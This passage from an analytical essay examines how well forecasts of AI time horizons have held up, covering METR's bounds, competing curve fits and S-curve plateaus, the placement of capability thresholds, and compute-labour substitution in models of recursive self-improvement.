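Anthropic's models came much closer to the bound or passed it. Opus 4.6 was at about 12 hours in February, two months before the date of METR's projection. The bound rises over time, so its value in early February would have been lower than in April, at about 8 to 10 hours on the old suite if it doubled every 90 or 172 days. In the spring, Mythos Preview had an estimate of at least 16 hours. That is above 13 hours 25 minutes but possibly not above the converted bound, and the confidence interval is too wide to show whether the model was past 20 hours.

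This doesn't count as a failure of METR's forecast, because the forecast used only OpenAI's growth rate and starting point. Anthropic was already ahead. Its Opus 4.5, also released in November 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the old suite, with an interval reaching 20 hours 25 minutes. METR's method would probably have given an upper bound above 20 hours for that model before adding any growth. So the method gave a useful answer for OpenAI partly because OpenAI's model was weaker and further from the limit of the tests.

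The two companies' growth rates also differed. OpenAI's horizon doubled about every seven months, almost exactly the long-run rate, between o3 in April 2025 (about 2 hours) and GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Anthropic's doubled roughly every 100 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 (1 hour) and Opus 4.6 a year later. These rates depend heavily on the choice of endpoints, and o3 was ahead of the trend when it appeared. But a government that had used METR's report as a forecast for the whole industry would have been badly misled, and it could not have seen the error from OpenAI's results alone.

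### One bound that held

A bound that holds once is weak evidence for the method behind it. A method whose bounds hold 97.5% of the time, as METR intends, is only about 1.6 times as likely to produce that result as one whose bounds hold 60% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that its bounds fail less than 2.5% of the time, METR would need around 120 independent forecasts without a failure. Six-month forecasts of the same trend, measured on mostly the same tasks, aren't close to independent. In November 2025, METR noted that it had been making such projections for only about eight months.

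A bound can also hold because it is too high to be useful. A bound of 100 hours would have passed the same test under standard scoring, but it would not have helped OpenAI judge whether it needed stronger safeguards. METR's bound of 13 hours 25 minutes was more than twice GPT-5.4's eventual horizon. That margin is reasonable for a safety claim, but it means the bound was not an especially precise forecast.

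It's also doubtful that METR's tests could have shown a clear failure. To estimate the longest horizon the old suite could measure, METR constructed an imaginary agent whose result on each task was the best that any real agent had achieved on it. This composite had a horizon of about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the problematic tasks. Both figures are below 20 hours, though METR treated them as lower bounds on what the suite could legitimately measure and did not think the suite was saturated. The January update more than doubled the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours, but METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called even the larger suite "nearly saturated". If OpenAI had released a model with a 25-hour horizon in April, METR could probably have said that the model was very strong, but not that its horizon was longer than 20 hours.

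The outcome makes extremely fast growth less likely, because OpenAI's public models did not show the doubling every 72 days or so that would have carried them past the 20-hour bound. It does not test METR's further judgement that a 20-hour model would be safe from these two dangers, because no measured OpenAI model reached that level.

### Forecasts of the growth rate

Other forecasts of AI growth have mostly been too low. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* found that o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max were each one to three months ahead of METR's original trend, in which task length doubles every seven months. Their task lengths were therefore about 10 to 35% longer than predicted. These errors are small compared with the uncertainty in each measurement, but all four predictions were too low.

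By early 2026 the gap was larger for the leading model. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour time horizon in February 2025, doubling every 207 days gives a little over 3 hours a year later. The faster 143-day rate that Kwa and colleagues found for recent models gives nearly 6 hours. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, although 6 hours is inside its confidence interval.

Kwa and colleagues also forecast that models would reach a one-month horizon (167 working hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. Nobody can score this forecast yet, but the early end of the range now looks more plausible than the late end. A one-month horizon is 3.8 doublings from Opus 4.6's 12 hours. Models would reach it in spring 2028 if the horizon doubled every 207 days, and in mid-2027 if it doubled every 131 days, which is METR's estimate for models since 2023. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was closer to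 8 hours, models would reach one month in late summer 2028 at the slower rate. For the date to fall within the original range, growth would have to slow down, or current measurements would have to be considerably too high.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar experience with cyberattack skills. It first estimated that ability doubled every 8 months, then revised this to 4.7 months, and newer models exceeded even the faster trend. Ability grows about 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second, so a one-year forecast from the original estimate would have been too low by a factor of two even if the revised rate had been right. This is more worrying than the misses in METR's series, because even such a large revision was not enough.

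Forecasters should allow for the possibility that growth will slow. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January update, predicts that it will likely do so in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) makes up a sizable share of spending on compute. The reasoning is that companies have gained from moving resources into this kind of training but can't keep raising its share forever. So far, OpenAI's seven-month doubling since o3 fits that prediction, but Anthropic's record does not. METR's tracker can't settle the question because its measurements become unreliable above 16 hours.

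A change of task suite can also look like a change in the growth rate. For models since 2023, METR estimated a doubling time of 165 days with the old tasks and 131 days with the new ones. The models were mostly the same, so the revision came largely from the change in tasks. Anyone scoring a 2025 forecast against 2026 data has to decide how much of any miss comes from real acceleration and how much from the new suite.

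### Forecasts for individual models

Another kind of forecast uses a model's results on other benchmarks to predict the horizon METR will measure. This is useful when METR hasn't yet tested the model. METR's measurement usually follows within weeks, so the forecasts are easy to check.

In December 2025, Epoch AI made predictions of this kind from its Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. Aigazine reported predicted horizons of 4.9 hours for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 3.5 hours for GPT-5.2 and 2.6 hours for Claude Opus 4.5. METR's estimates on its new suite were about 4 hours, 6.6 hours and 5.3 hours. The Gemini prediction was somewhat too high, and the other two were about half of METR's estimates. Epoch's method also ranked Gemini first of the three, though it had the shortest horizon in METR's estimates.

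The change of task suite explains part of this, especially for GPT-5.2, but little of the forecast error for Opus 4.5, whose horizon was already 4 hours 49 minutes on the old tasks.

These predictions failed even though, according to Aigazine, the index accounted for 92% of the variation in METR's past measurements (an R² of 0.92). Horizons range from minutes for older models to hours for recent ones, so a method can achieve a high R² by getting that broad rise right and still be wrong by a factor of two about any particular model. An error of that size equals several months of progress, which matters when the question is whether a model has crossed a threshold.

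Informal forecasts did no better. In early February 2026, respondents to a small online poll predicted average time horizons of 7.9 hours for Opus 4.6 and 8.7 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex. METR's figures are 12 and 6.5 hours, so the respondents expected the wrong model to lead. Later that month, a benchmark-based estimate for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was 11 hours, but METR measured 5 hours 50 minutes. These forecasts missed in both directions, which suggests that the methods are noisy rather than consistently pessimistic, but there are too few cases to establish that.

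### When current models can't do the task at all

All of these forecasts start from tasks that models already complete at least some of the time. In an essay for Epoch AI, *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) argues that extrapolation works much worse for abilities that current models lack almost entirely. If a model scores close to zero on a test, there is hardly any trend to extend. A straight line through such scores might put success decades away, but benchmark scores have often risen abruptly after a long period near zero.

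Erdil gives several examples of people who relied too much on what AI could do at the time. In 2013, the economists Frey and Osborne expected computers to do best at tasks for which a programmer could write explicit rules. Deep learning then produced systems that do many tasks without such rules. In 2016, the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and couldn't do. The table omits programming, mathematics and image generation, which were among the most prominent abilities of AI systems by 2025.

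This is a serious problem for lists of capability thresholds, which might leave out a dangerous ability because no current model shows any sign of it. It is less of a problem for METR's projection, because METR fitted a rate to repeated measurements and extended it by six months, while Frey and Osborne were judging which kinds of task computers would learn and Ng was describing the AI of his time. Erdil accepts that extrapolation is often the more reliable way to predict progress on tasks AI can already do at some minimal level, and he mainly criticizes forecasts that reach beyond a few years.

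He instead reasons from what the human brain needs. He estimates that the brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, which comes to about 10^24 operations over the billion or so seconds a person lives by age 30. The largest AI systems had passed that amount of training compute about two years before he wrote. He thinks companies also have enough data for most tasks but lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's.

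Erdil assumes that finding such an algorithm could take anywhere from the amount of computing already used on AI, which he puts at 10^26 to 10^30 operations, up to 10^45 operations. He takes 10^45 as the upper end because it is a physical limit on how much useful computation could have taken place during evolution. He treats every factor of ten in that range as equally likely. If cumulative spending on compute rises a thousandfold by the end of the decade, AI developers cover three of the 15 factors of ten between 10^30 and 10^45. That gives a 20% chance of finding the algorithm, which he halves to 10% in case his model is wrong. He thinks the real chance of human-level AI by 2030 is significantly higher, because developers can use extra computing power to make up for a worse algorithm, but he can't say how much higher.

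This approach has even less data behind it than a trend line. Starting from 10^26 operations instead of 10^30 changes the result only from 20% to 16%, but the upper end matters much more. If the search would take at most 10^36 operations instead of 10^45, the result is 50%. The 10^45 figure is a limit on what evolution could have used, not an estimate of what AI developers will need. No experiment has narrowed it down, so it is weakly identified. METR's trend at least rests on repeated measurements of real models, and tests of new models can disprove it within months.

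That reply is right about the brain-based estimate, but extrapolation still doesn't work when there is no trend to extrapolate. METR's approach is clearly better for a six-month forecast of software ability, but neither method can support a narrow range of dates for a threshold that requires something no model has yet done. Erdil's calculation is still useful in that case as a warning against treating a score of zero as evidence that the ability is far away.

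METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max two projects that would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours each: a text-based adventure game and a program that tells users when and where to stargaze. The model failed all five attempts at each project, three of which were made by an early version, and GPT-5 had also failed every time. Five failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate as high as 45%, so the unchanged pass rate does not rule out progress. On the stargazing program, METR saw one partial success that got notably further than GPT-5 had. Recording how far each attempt gets would give forecasters a trend to work with before the first full success.

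## Why do curves that fit the past equally well disagree about the crossing date?

METR's projection for OpenAI extended one exponential trend by six months. Most plausible curves stay close together over such a short period, but a forecast several years ahead depends heavily on which curve the forecaster picks. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) fitted four curves to the same METR results and found that they matched the past data similarly well but gave very different future crossing dates.

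### Four curves for one record

METR first estimates each AI model's time horizon, then draws a straight line through the logarithms of those horizons over time. Moss did both at once with an *item-response model*, a standard tool in educational testing since the 1960s. It gives each student an ability score θ, and each exam question a difficulty b and a "discrimination" a, which measures how sharply the question separates strong students from weak ones. The chance of a correct answer is

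p = σ(a · (θ − b)).

Here the AI models are the students and METR's tasks are the questions. Moss assumed that a task's difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human, but allowed individual tasks to be harder or easier than this trend. Many are far from it. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as a typical task 4.7 times as long.

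Moss then tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time. If ability grows in a straight line, the horizon grows exponentially, doubling at a constant rate. With a quadratic curve, each doubling takes less time than the one before. A power law can speed up or slow down, and in Moss's fit it sped up. A saturating curve is S-shaped and levels off at a ceiling.

All four fit the record up to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, about equally well. Their Brier scores (the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the actual pass or failure) were all about 0.067. Moss also compared how well they predicted results left out of the fit, by adding up the logarithm of the probability that each curve gave to each result. The totals differed by at most about 6 points. The forecasts were much further apart:

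| Shape | Average date for a one-month horizon (95% interval) | Average date for a 125-year horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
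| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

Some forecasters associate the 125-year horizon with automated coding. The ranges are *credible intervals*, which contain the true value with 95% probability if the shape of the curve and the *prior* are right. A prior is the probabilities that a forecaster assigns before looking at the data.

The linear and quadratic curves give crossing dates 10 months apart for a one-month horizon and 31 months apart for a 125-year horizon. For the 125-year horizon, the linear interval begins 18 months after the average date from the quadratic curve, which fits equally well, so a reader who saw only the linear interval would not learn about the earlier date. The intervals for both curves are also too narrow, as Moss acknowledges, because the analysis treats METR's human times as exact.

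These dates are not directly comparable with the one-month forecasts in the previous section, because Moss's "month" is probably about 730 calendar hours, whereas Kwa and colleagues used 167 working hours. If the linear trend, which doubles every 4.3 months, reached 167 hours in September 2028, it would have been at only about 50 minutes in December 2025, when METR measured GPT-5.2 at more than six hours.

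The scores also barely test the trend, which makes the near-tie between the curves less surprising. Each AI model in the fit has its own ability estimate, which can lie above or below the curve. If the scoring leaves out one of a model's results, the others still show roughly how able the model is, whatever shape the forecaster assumed for the curve. A harder test would hide every result for the newest models and predict those results from the older models.

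### What METR's staff replied

METR's staff replied that their record goes back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that some of Moss's curves would probably fit the earlier years badly. They expected a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law to fit the whole period best.

Moss then refitted all four curves to the old and new data together, and the gap in predictive scores shrank to about 3 points. But the combined data has a visible kink around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024. A single smooth curve fits that kink poorly, so Moss prefers to use only the recent data.

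METR reasonably argues that a strongly accelerating curve should also have to fit the slow early years. But old data helps choose between curves only if the same process produced the old and new results, and the kink is evidence that it didn't. The kink doesn't favour a steady exponential either. Moss would have liked to try two straight lines that meet around the release of OpenAI's o1, the first of its "reasoning" models. That curve might well fit best, but it couldn't be used to predict when the next kink will come.

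METR's staff also disputed Moss's claim that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. Moss distinguishes a task of average difficulty for its length ("typical") from one picked at random from all tasks of that length ("marginal"). The marginal 80% horizon is shorter because unusually hard tasks lower the success rate more than easy ones raise it. For a model that METR's staff took to be Claude Opus 4.5, Moss's typical horizon was about 110 minutes and the marginal one about 5 minutes. METR's figure was 42 minutes.

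METR's staff argued that their method is closer to the marginal case because each of their curves already averages over easy and hard tasks of the same length. Moss conceded that METR's method does not measure the typical case, but still doubted that it measures the marginal one. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspected that Moss's model counts errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. This is plausible because many of METR's long tasks have no measured human time.

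The dispute also affects the crossing dates, although for very distant thresholds the choice of curve matters more. Using the marginal 80% horizon instead of the typical one delays the crossing of the one-month threshold by 20 months on the linear trend and 11 months on the quadratic one.

### Why the ceiling of an S-curve stays hidden

Moss's saturating curve shows the problem in its most extreme form, because it fits the same data and almost never reaches one month. An S-curve for the horizon h, starting at one hour and at first doubling every four months, has the formula

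h(t) = K / (1 + K · 2^(−t/4)),

where t is the time in months and K is the ceiling in hours. Early on, K · 2^(−t/4) is much larger than 1, so the 1 makes almost no difference. K then cancels out, leaving h ≈ 2^(t/4), which is plain exponential growth. The early data therefore contain hardly any information about the ceiling.

The table compares three ceilings with growth that has none. All four curves start at about one hour.

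| Ceiling | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 36 | Reaches 160 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 h | 64 h | 512 h | Month 29 |
| 10,000 hours | 8.0 h | 64 h | 487 h | Month 29 |
| 200 hours | 7.7 h | 48 h | 144 h | Month 39 |
| 100 hours | 7.4 h | 39 h | 84 h | Never |

A forecaster at month 12 would have to distinguish 7.4 hours from 8.0. According to METR (2026), its error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, and they are wider for recent models. A slightly faster growth rate would also hide most of the difference.

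With a ceiling of 100 hours, the S-curve bends at 50 hours, around month 27, and doesn't fall to half the exponential's value until then. Combined results from many models might reveal the slowdown somewhat earlier. But METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, so with its current suite it could miss the bend even as it happened.

Once the bend is visible, the ceiling is much easier to estimate, because a logistic curve bends at exactly half its final height. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* found that, for Brazil's Zika outbreaks of 2015 and 2016, the estimated final size of the epidemic settled only once the data extended slightly past the bend. Information other than case counts could help earlier. Mosquito numbers fall sharply from May each year, so the bend probably came before May 2016, and fixing its date in advance made the estimated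 size settle as more data came in.

### The same problem in an epidemic

Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, studied whether anyone could have forecast the peak of Spain's first wave of COVID-19 while cases were still rising. They took a standard epidemic model and added a group of people in confinement. People enter confinement at a rate of q per day and leave it at a rate of p. Confinement brings the epidemic under control only if

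R₀ · p / (p + q) < 1,

where R₀ is the number of people that one infected person would infect at the start. With the middle values of their fit (R₀ about 20, q = 0.062 and p = 0.007), the left side is about 2. Infections then go on growing, just more slowly than before. If p were below about 0.003, they would peak and fall. A tiny difference in how many people leave confinement each day therefore separates two completely different futures.

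Castro and colleagues fitted this model to Spanish data up to 29 March 2020. It matched the past well, but the two ends of its 95% range gave almost opposite forecasts, with the curve flattening at one end and still growing exponentially at the other. The model gave a 26% chance that there would be a peak at all. Infections peaked around 18 April, but Spain had tightened its lockdown on 30 March, so the peak doesn't show that 26% was too low for the conditions when the forecast was made.

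Better data would not have solved the problem. Castro and colleagues also generated error-free artificial data from a version of the model in which confinement fails. When they fitted the model to only the growth phase of these data, it still produced a wide range of possible futures and gave a 3% chance that confinement would succeed. Adding more days of data did not always narrow the range.

The Spanish curve was already bending before the peak, but that didn't show a peak was coming, because in this model the curve also bends when the epidemic is settling into slower exponential growth. A slowdown in the growth of AI time horizons could likewise mean a longer doubling time rather than an approaching ceiling. Castro and colleagues point out that a logistic curve can't represent a shift to slower exponential growth, because every logistic curve ends in a plateau.

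The ceiling of an AI curve is even harder to estimate than that of an epidemic curve. An epidemic must eventually run out of people to infect, and their number is known, but nobody has an equivalent number for AI ability.

### A predicted plateau and the models released since

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The fit placed the bend at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

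Ge and colleagues' S-curve has a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. The horizons are in minutes, so the typical misses are about 5 and 18 minutes. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair. They chose the S-curve to minimise exactly this error, while METR fits its line to the logarithms of the horizons. The S-curve also has an extra parameter, and they scored both curves on the data used to fit them.

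They also propose a more detailed model, which multiplies two S-curves:

h = γ₁ · B(t) · (1 + γ₂ · R(t)).

B is the ability of the base model and R is the contribution from training it to reason step by step. γ₁ and γ₂ set the size of each effect. When two quantities multiply, their percentage growth rates roughly add, so fast progress in reasoning can keep the product growing while the base model's ability levels off. In their fit, the base model's curve bends in November 2024 and the reasoning curve in June 2026.

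This model has an error of 204, while a version that replaces the S-curves with exponentials has an error of 2,875. But METR's exponential has an error of only 340 on the same measure. The errors of the two exponential models differ by a factor of more than eight, which suggests that the error depends heavily on how each model was fitted, as well as on its shape.

Ge and colleagues prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves first grows exponentially, then more and more slowly, and levels off after the last bend. This explains how a plateau could follow a long period of exponential growth, but it doesn't show that one is near, because we can't tell from the data how many more technologies will add S-curves to the product. They say that the plateau is "baked into" their model unless another breakthrough arrives, and that they aim to show how fragile exponential forecasts are. The data up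 to November 2025 support that more modest claim.

Later models have ruled out the single S-curve. GPT-5 came out two months after the estimated bend and had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the old task suite. The curve was probably lower than that at the bend, and its ceiling is twice its height there, so the ceiling would be below about 4.5 hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in the same month as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max but is not among the 15 models, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. That is slightly above the ceiling, but the interval for its horizon starts at 1 hour 49 minutes, so this result alone would not have been enough to reject the curve.

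Claude Mythos Preview is much stronger evidence because METR's interval for it starts at 8.5 hours. Raising the ceiling by 55%, as much as GPT-5's horizon rose when METR changed its suite, would bring it to only about 7 hours.

The two-part model is harder to test. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so the strong models of that spring don't count against it any more than against the exponential. Horizons are now too long for METR's tracker to show whether they levelled off afterwards. Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores gives some indication up to the date of the predicted bend, though its points don't convert into hours. The index had not flattened by then. Its highest score rose from 153.1 for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and the 95% ranges of the two scores don't overlap.

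A later version of the paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, keeps the argument and adds a call for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts. The essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) treats the original paper as its prime example of announcing a bend too early, and compares it with energy forecasts that predicted, year after year, that solar power's growth was about to level off.

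### The scale itself is unknown beyond 30 hours

Moss disagrees with Ge and colleagues about how ability changes over time, but a forecast in hours also needs a way to convert ability into hours. Nguyen and Fithian estimated this conversion and found that difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, except for the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. Moss had also looked for curvature in this relationship and saw little.

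They also plotted each model's ability score without converting it into hours. The rescaled scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). They conclude that METR's method may in effect measure ability on its own scale, which happens to look like hours because the conversion is close to linear over most of the suite. Their analysis doesn't use release dates, and they don't dispute the exponential growth in the record.

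Nobody has observed the conversion beyond 30 hours, and its shape there could change a crossing date substantially. If difficulty stops rising between 30 and 450 hours, a 15-fold range like that from 2 to 30 minutes, a model that reached 30 hours would soon reach 450. Otherwise, those 3.9 doublings would take about 17 months at Moss's doubling time of 4.3 months. If difficulty rises twice as steeply beyond 30 hours, going from 30 to 160 hours would take about 21 months instead of 10.

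A forecaster could therefore predict the growth of ability correctly and still miss the crossing date by more than a year. More results from the current test suite won't help, because they all come from the part of the scale that evaluators already know.

### When the prior decides

In Bayesian statistics, the odds between two curves after seeing the data are the odds beforehand multiplied by how much better one curve predicted the data. If both predicted it equally well, the odds don't change, so the forecast crossing date depends mostly on the forecaster's prior.

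Moss also tried a curve in which the horizon becomes infinite on a particular date. The data barely moved the estimate of that date from its prior, so the estimate is essentially an assumption. Moss let AI coding assistants choose the priors and did not test how other choices would change the results, expecting the choice to matter little with so much data. That is reasonable for the doubling time, which many results constrain, but less convincing for the ceiling of the saturating curve, because a very high ceiling fits early data as well as no ceiling at all. The finding that this curve almost never reaches one month therefore probably depends heavily on the prior.

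Simple rules of thumb also contain priors. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* suggests that, without a good model of the process, people should expect a trend to last about as long again as it already has. It dates the current era of AI scaling from 2019, so the trend is seven years old and has a 22% chance of ending within two years (1 − 7/9). But a trend's age under this rule is measured from its last change, and Epoch AI dates an acceleration in METR's horizons to October 2024. If that is the starting point, the trend was about 19 months old when the essay appeared in May 2026, and the chance of a change within two years is 56%. That change could be a speed-up as well as a slowdown.

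*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely by language models, recommends transparent sensitivity analyses of influential forecasting models. The simplest way to show sensitivity to the choice of curve is to publish a separate result for each shape, as Moss did, before combining any of them.

If the forecaster then wants a single answer, the report should state the weight on each shape, because different weights give different dates from the same data. With equal weights on Moss's linear, power-law and quadratic curves, the average date for a 125-year horizon is December 2030. With 80% on the linear curve and 10% on each of the others, the average is January 2032. With 10% on the linear curve and 45% on each of the others, it is June 2030.

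A forecaster who includes the saturating curve can't give an average crossing date, because some of the probability is on never crossing, but can still give the chance of a crossing by a certain date. Moss's other three curves almost all reach a one-month horizon by the end of May 2029, so a forecaster who puts 30% on the saturating curve should report a chance of about 70% by then.

It also helps to say which future result would change the weights. The quadratic curve reaches a one-month horizon in November 2027, 10 months before the linear trend does. At the linear trend's doubling time, that delay means its horizon in November 2027 is one-fifth as long. METR could detect a gap of that size, but only with longer tasks than its current suite has.

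## How much depends on where the threshold lies?

A forecaster who knew the right curve would still have to set another parameter, the point on the curve where the danger begins. Forecasters usually set it by judgement. METR, for example, has published its reasons for claiming that a model with a 20-hour horizon would be unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold.

METR first said that such a model would have less than a 50% chance of completing projects that take an expert programmer more than 20 hours, such as rebuilding a Flash game by interacting with it. The model's 80% horizon would probably be about four times shorter, so it would also fail more than one in five day-long tasks.

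METR had also seen models do worse in practice than on tests. Agents that could solve many hour-long programming problems made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. In METR's early-2025 study, experienced open-source developers gained little or nothing from AI help, even though models already had time horizons of about an hour.

If AI writes all the code instantly but people still spend a fraction f of the original time checking, correcting and understanding it, the speedup can't exceed 1/f. METR thinks f is above 10% in at least some areas, which would keep the speedup there below tenfold.

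This argument explains why METR thought 20 hours was too little, but not how much would be enough. Much the same argument could be made for 15 hours or 40. It also assumes that people keep reviewing the code. A company willing to accept more errors could lower f without any rise in the horizon by letting models check each other's work.

### Moving the threshold or changing the growth rate

If the horizon is h today, the threshold is H and the doubling time is D days, the crossing is

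D · log₂(H / h)

days away. The table starts from 16 hours, METR's minimum estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, and uses METR's doubling times for the periods since 2024 (89 days), 2023 (131 days) and 2019 (196 days).

| Threshold | Doublings | At 89 days | At 131 days | At 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (a working month) | 3.4 | 300 days | 440 days | 665 days |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 7.0 | 620 days | 910 days | 1,370 days |
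| 6,000 hours (three working years) | 8.6 | 760 days | 1,120 days | 1,675 days |

Counting from the model's release in April 2026, the one-month and one-year crossings range from February 2027 to the start of 2030.

At the middle growth rate, raising the threshold from one month to one year delays the forecast crossing by about 470 days. Going from the fastest rate to the slowest delays the one-month crossing by about 360 days and the one-year crossing by about 745. The choice of threshold therefore matters more than the growth rate when the threshold is close, but less when it is far away. Setting the threshold ten times too high always adds 3.3 doublings, while an error in the doubling time shifts the forecast date further with each remaining doubling.

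METR's 95% confidence interval for the 131-day doubling time is 107 to 161 days, which puts the one-month crossing between 360 and 545 days away. That 185-day range is much smaller than the 470 days between the one-month and one-year crossings. Data from each new model also helps narrow the estimate of the doubling time, but not the position of the threshold.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, cut the horizon it requires for automated coding from three years to one. That removes 1.6 doublings, so the forecast crossing comes about 140, 210 or 310 days earlier at the three rates, without any new measurement of AI. The 125-year horizon that Moss used, which some forecasters also associate with automated coding, is seven doublings longer than one year. At 131 days per doubling, those take two and a half years.

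### How much work lies beyond a given horizon?

A less arbitrary way to set the threshold is to ask how much research work a model with a given horizon could do. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, assumes that a model can do every task up to its horizon and none beyond it. The share of working hours that only people can do then shrinks in proportion to

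h^(−k),

where a larger k means that less of the work is in very long tasks. Tadepalli estimates k at 1.31 from the 96 METR tasks with timed human attempts, so each doubling of the horizon automates 60% of what remains. The plausible range for k is 0.52 to 1.87.

That range leaves the threshold very uncertain. Suppose danger begins when AI can do nine tenths of the work that it could not yet do when its horizon was 16 hours. The horizon must then grow by a factor of 10^(1/k). The threshold is 93 hours with Tadepalli's central value, and 55 hours or about 1,340 hours at the two ends of the range. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, AI will cross the threshold in about 330 days with the central value, and in about 230 or 840 days at the two ends.

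Even the central value describes METR's test tasks, which METR did not choose to represent AI researchers' daily work. Anthropic has better data. It has sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task and rated how far each is automated, but, as Tadepalli notes, it has published only totals. With the full list, outsiders could estimate k from real research work.

### Can more researchers make up for scarce computing power?

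Automating most of the work might still not speed up progress much, because AI research needs computing power to run experiments as well as people or models to think of them. If extra thinking can replace experiments, for example through better experimental design, adding many automated researchers would speed up progress a great deal. Otherwise, they would spend most of their time waiting for computing power.

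Economists describe this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At σ = 0 the two are useful only in fixed proportions, and above 1 they replace each other easily. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, assume that the quality of algorithms, A, improves at the rate

θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ.

K is computing power for research and L is research labour, both human and AI. The exponent φ captures how past progress affects the difficulty of finding new ideas, λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated effort, and θ sets the scale. Research effort F combines the two inputs:

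F = (γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)),

where γ is the weight on computing power. The effect of σ is easiest to see in an example. Suppose that K stays fixed, both inputs start at 1 and they have equal weight.

| σ | Research effort after labour grows 1,000-fold | Labour needed to double research effort |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 330 times as much | 3.2 times as much |
| 1 | 32 times as much | 4 times as much |
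| 0.5 | Just under twice as much | No amount is enough |
| 0 | No change | No amount is enough |

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a doubling of the pace of progress. In the first row, if no effort is duplicated, a company would initially need about three times as much research labour to reach that pace. In the last two rows, even unlimited AI labour would not initially double the pace. The same model could therefore be far beyond the threshold or unable to reach it, depending on σ.

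Whitfill and Wu also ask under what conditions progress would keep accelerating until it exploded, with no extra computing power or staff. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires φ + λ > 1, which they consider possible on existing evidence. If σ is below 1, it requires φ > 1, which they find fairly implausible because a constant number of human researchers could then have produced an explosion without AI.

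They estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over that time, so a strong shift towards computing power suggests that it can replace labour. They got 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, from 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

They then counted experiments close to the size of the leading models instead of raw computing power, since larger models need larger experiments. This gave an estimate of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that researchers can't replace such experiments at all.

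The answers conflict because the price of a unit of computing power fell while the leading models grew so quickly that a full-size experiment became more expensive. Companies were therefore shifting towards a cheaper input if the input is computing power, or continuing to pay for a more expensive one if it is full-size experiments. Both trends ran through the same decade at the same four companies, so the data contain little that could separate the two explanations, and σ is only weakly identified.

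Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always one third of training computing power, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming in the second version that the number of large experiments never changed. It also builds training computing power into the quantity they were trying to explain. The second version's closer fit (an R² of 0.98 compared with 0.86) is therefore little reason to prefer it.

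Another estimate for OpenAI in 2024 puts experiments at 90% of research and development computing power and final training runs at 10%. That makes the ratio of experiments to final training runs nine to one instead of one to three, though the categories may differ. Using the wrong ratio would not have biased the results if the true ratio stayed constant, but a change over the decade could have biased both.

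### Measuring the feedback directly

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), the survey that cites this estimate, calls the evidence on substitution inconclusive. It argues that forecasters don't need to settle the question, because they need to know only how strongly a gain in AI ability now raises research productivity, not the whole formula for research effort. Its condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three quantities: how much extra research improves algorithms, how much AI ability adds to research, and how much better algorithms add to AI ability. If the product is above 1, each round of progress speeds up the next.

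Using Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that for the acceleration to be self-sustaining, one extra point of AI ability would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Reported gains among AI engineers suggest that the increase has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. On this estimate, the effect would have to grow by two thirds to reach the threshold, and they see ample evidence that it has been growing.

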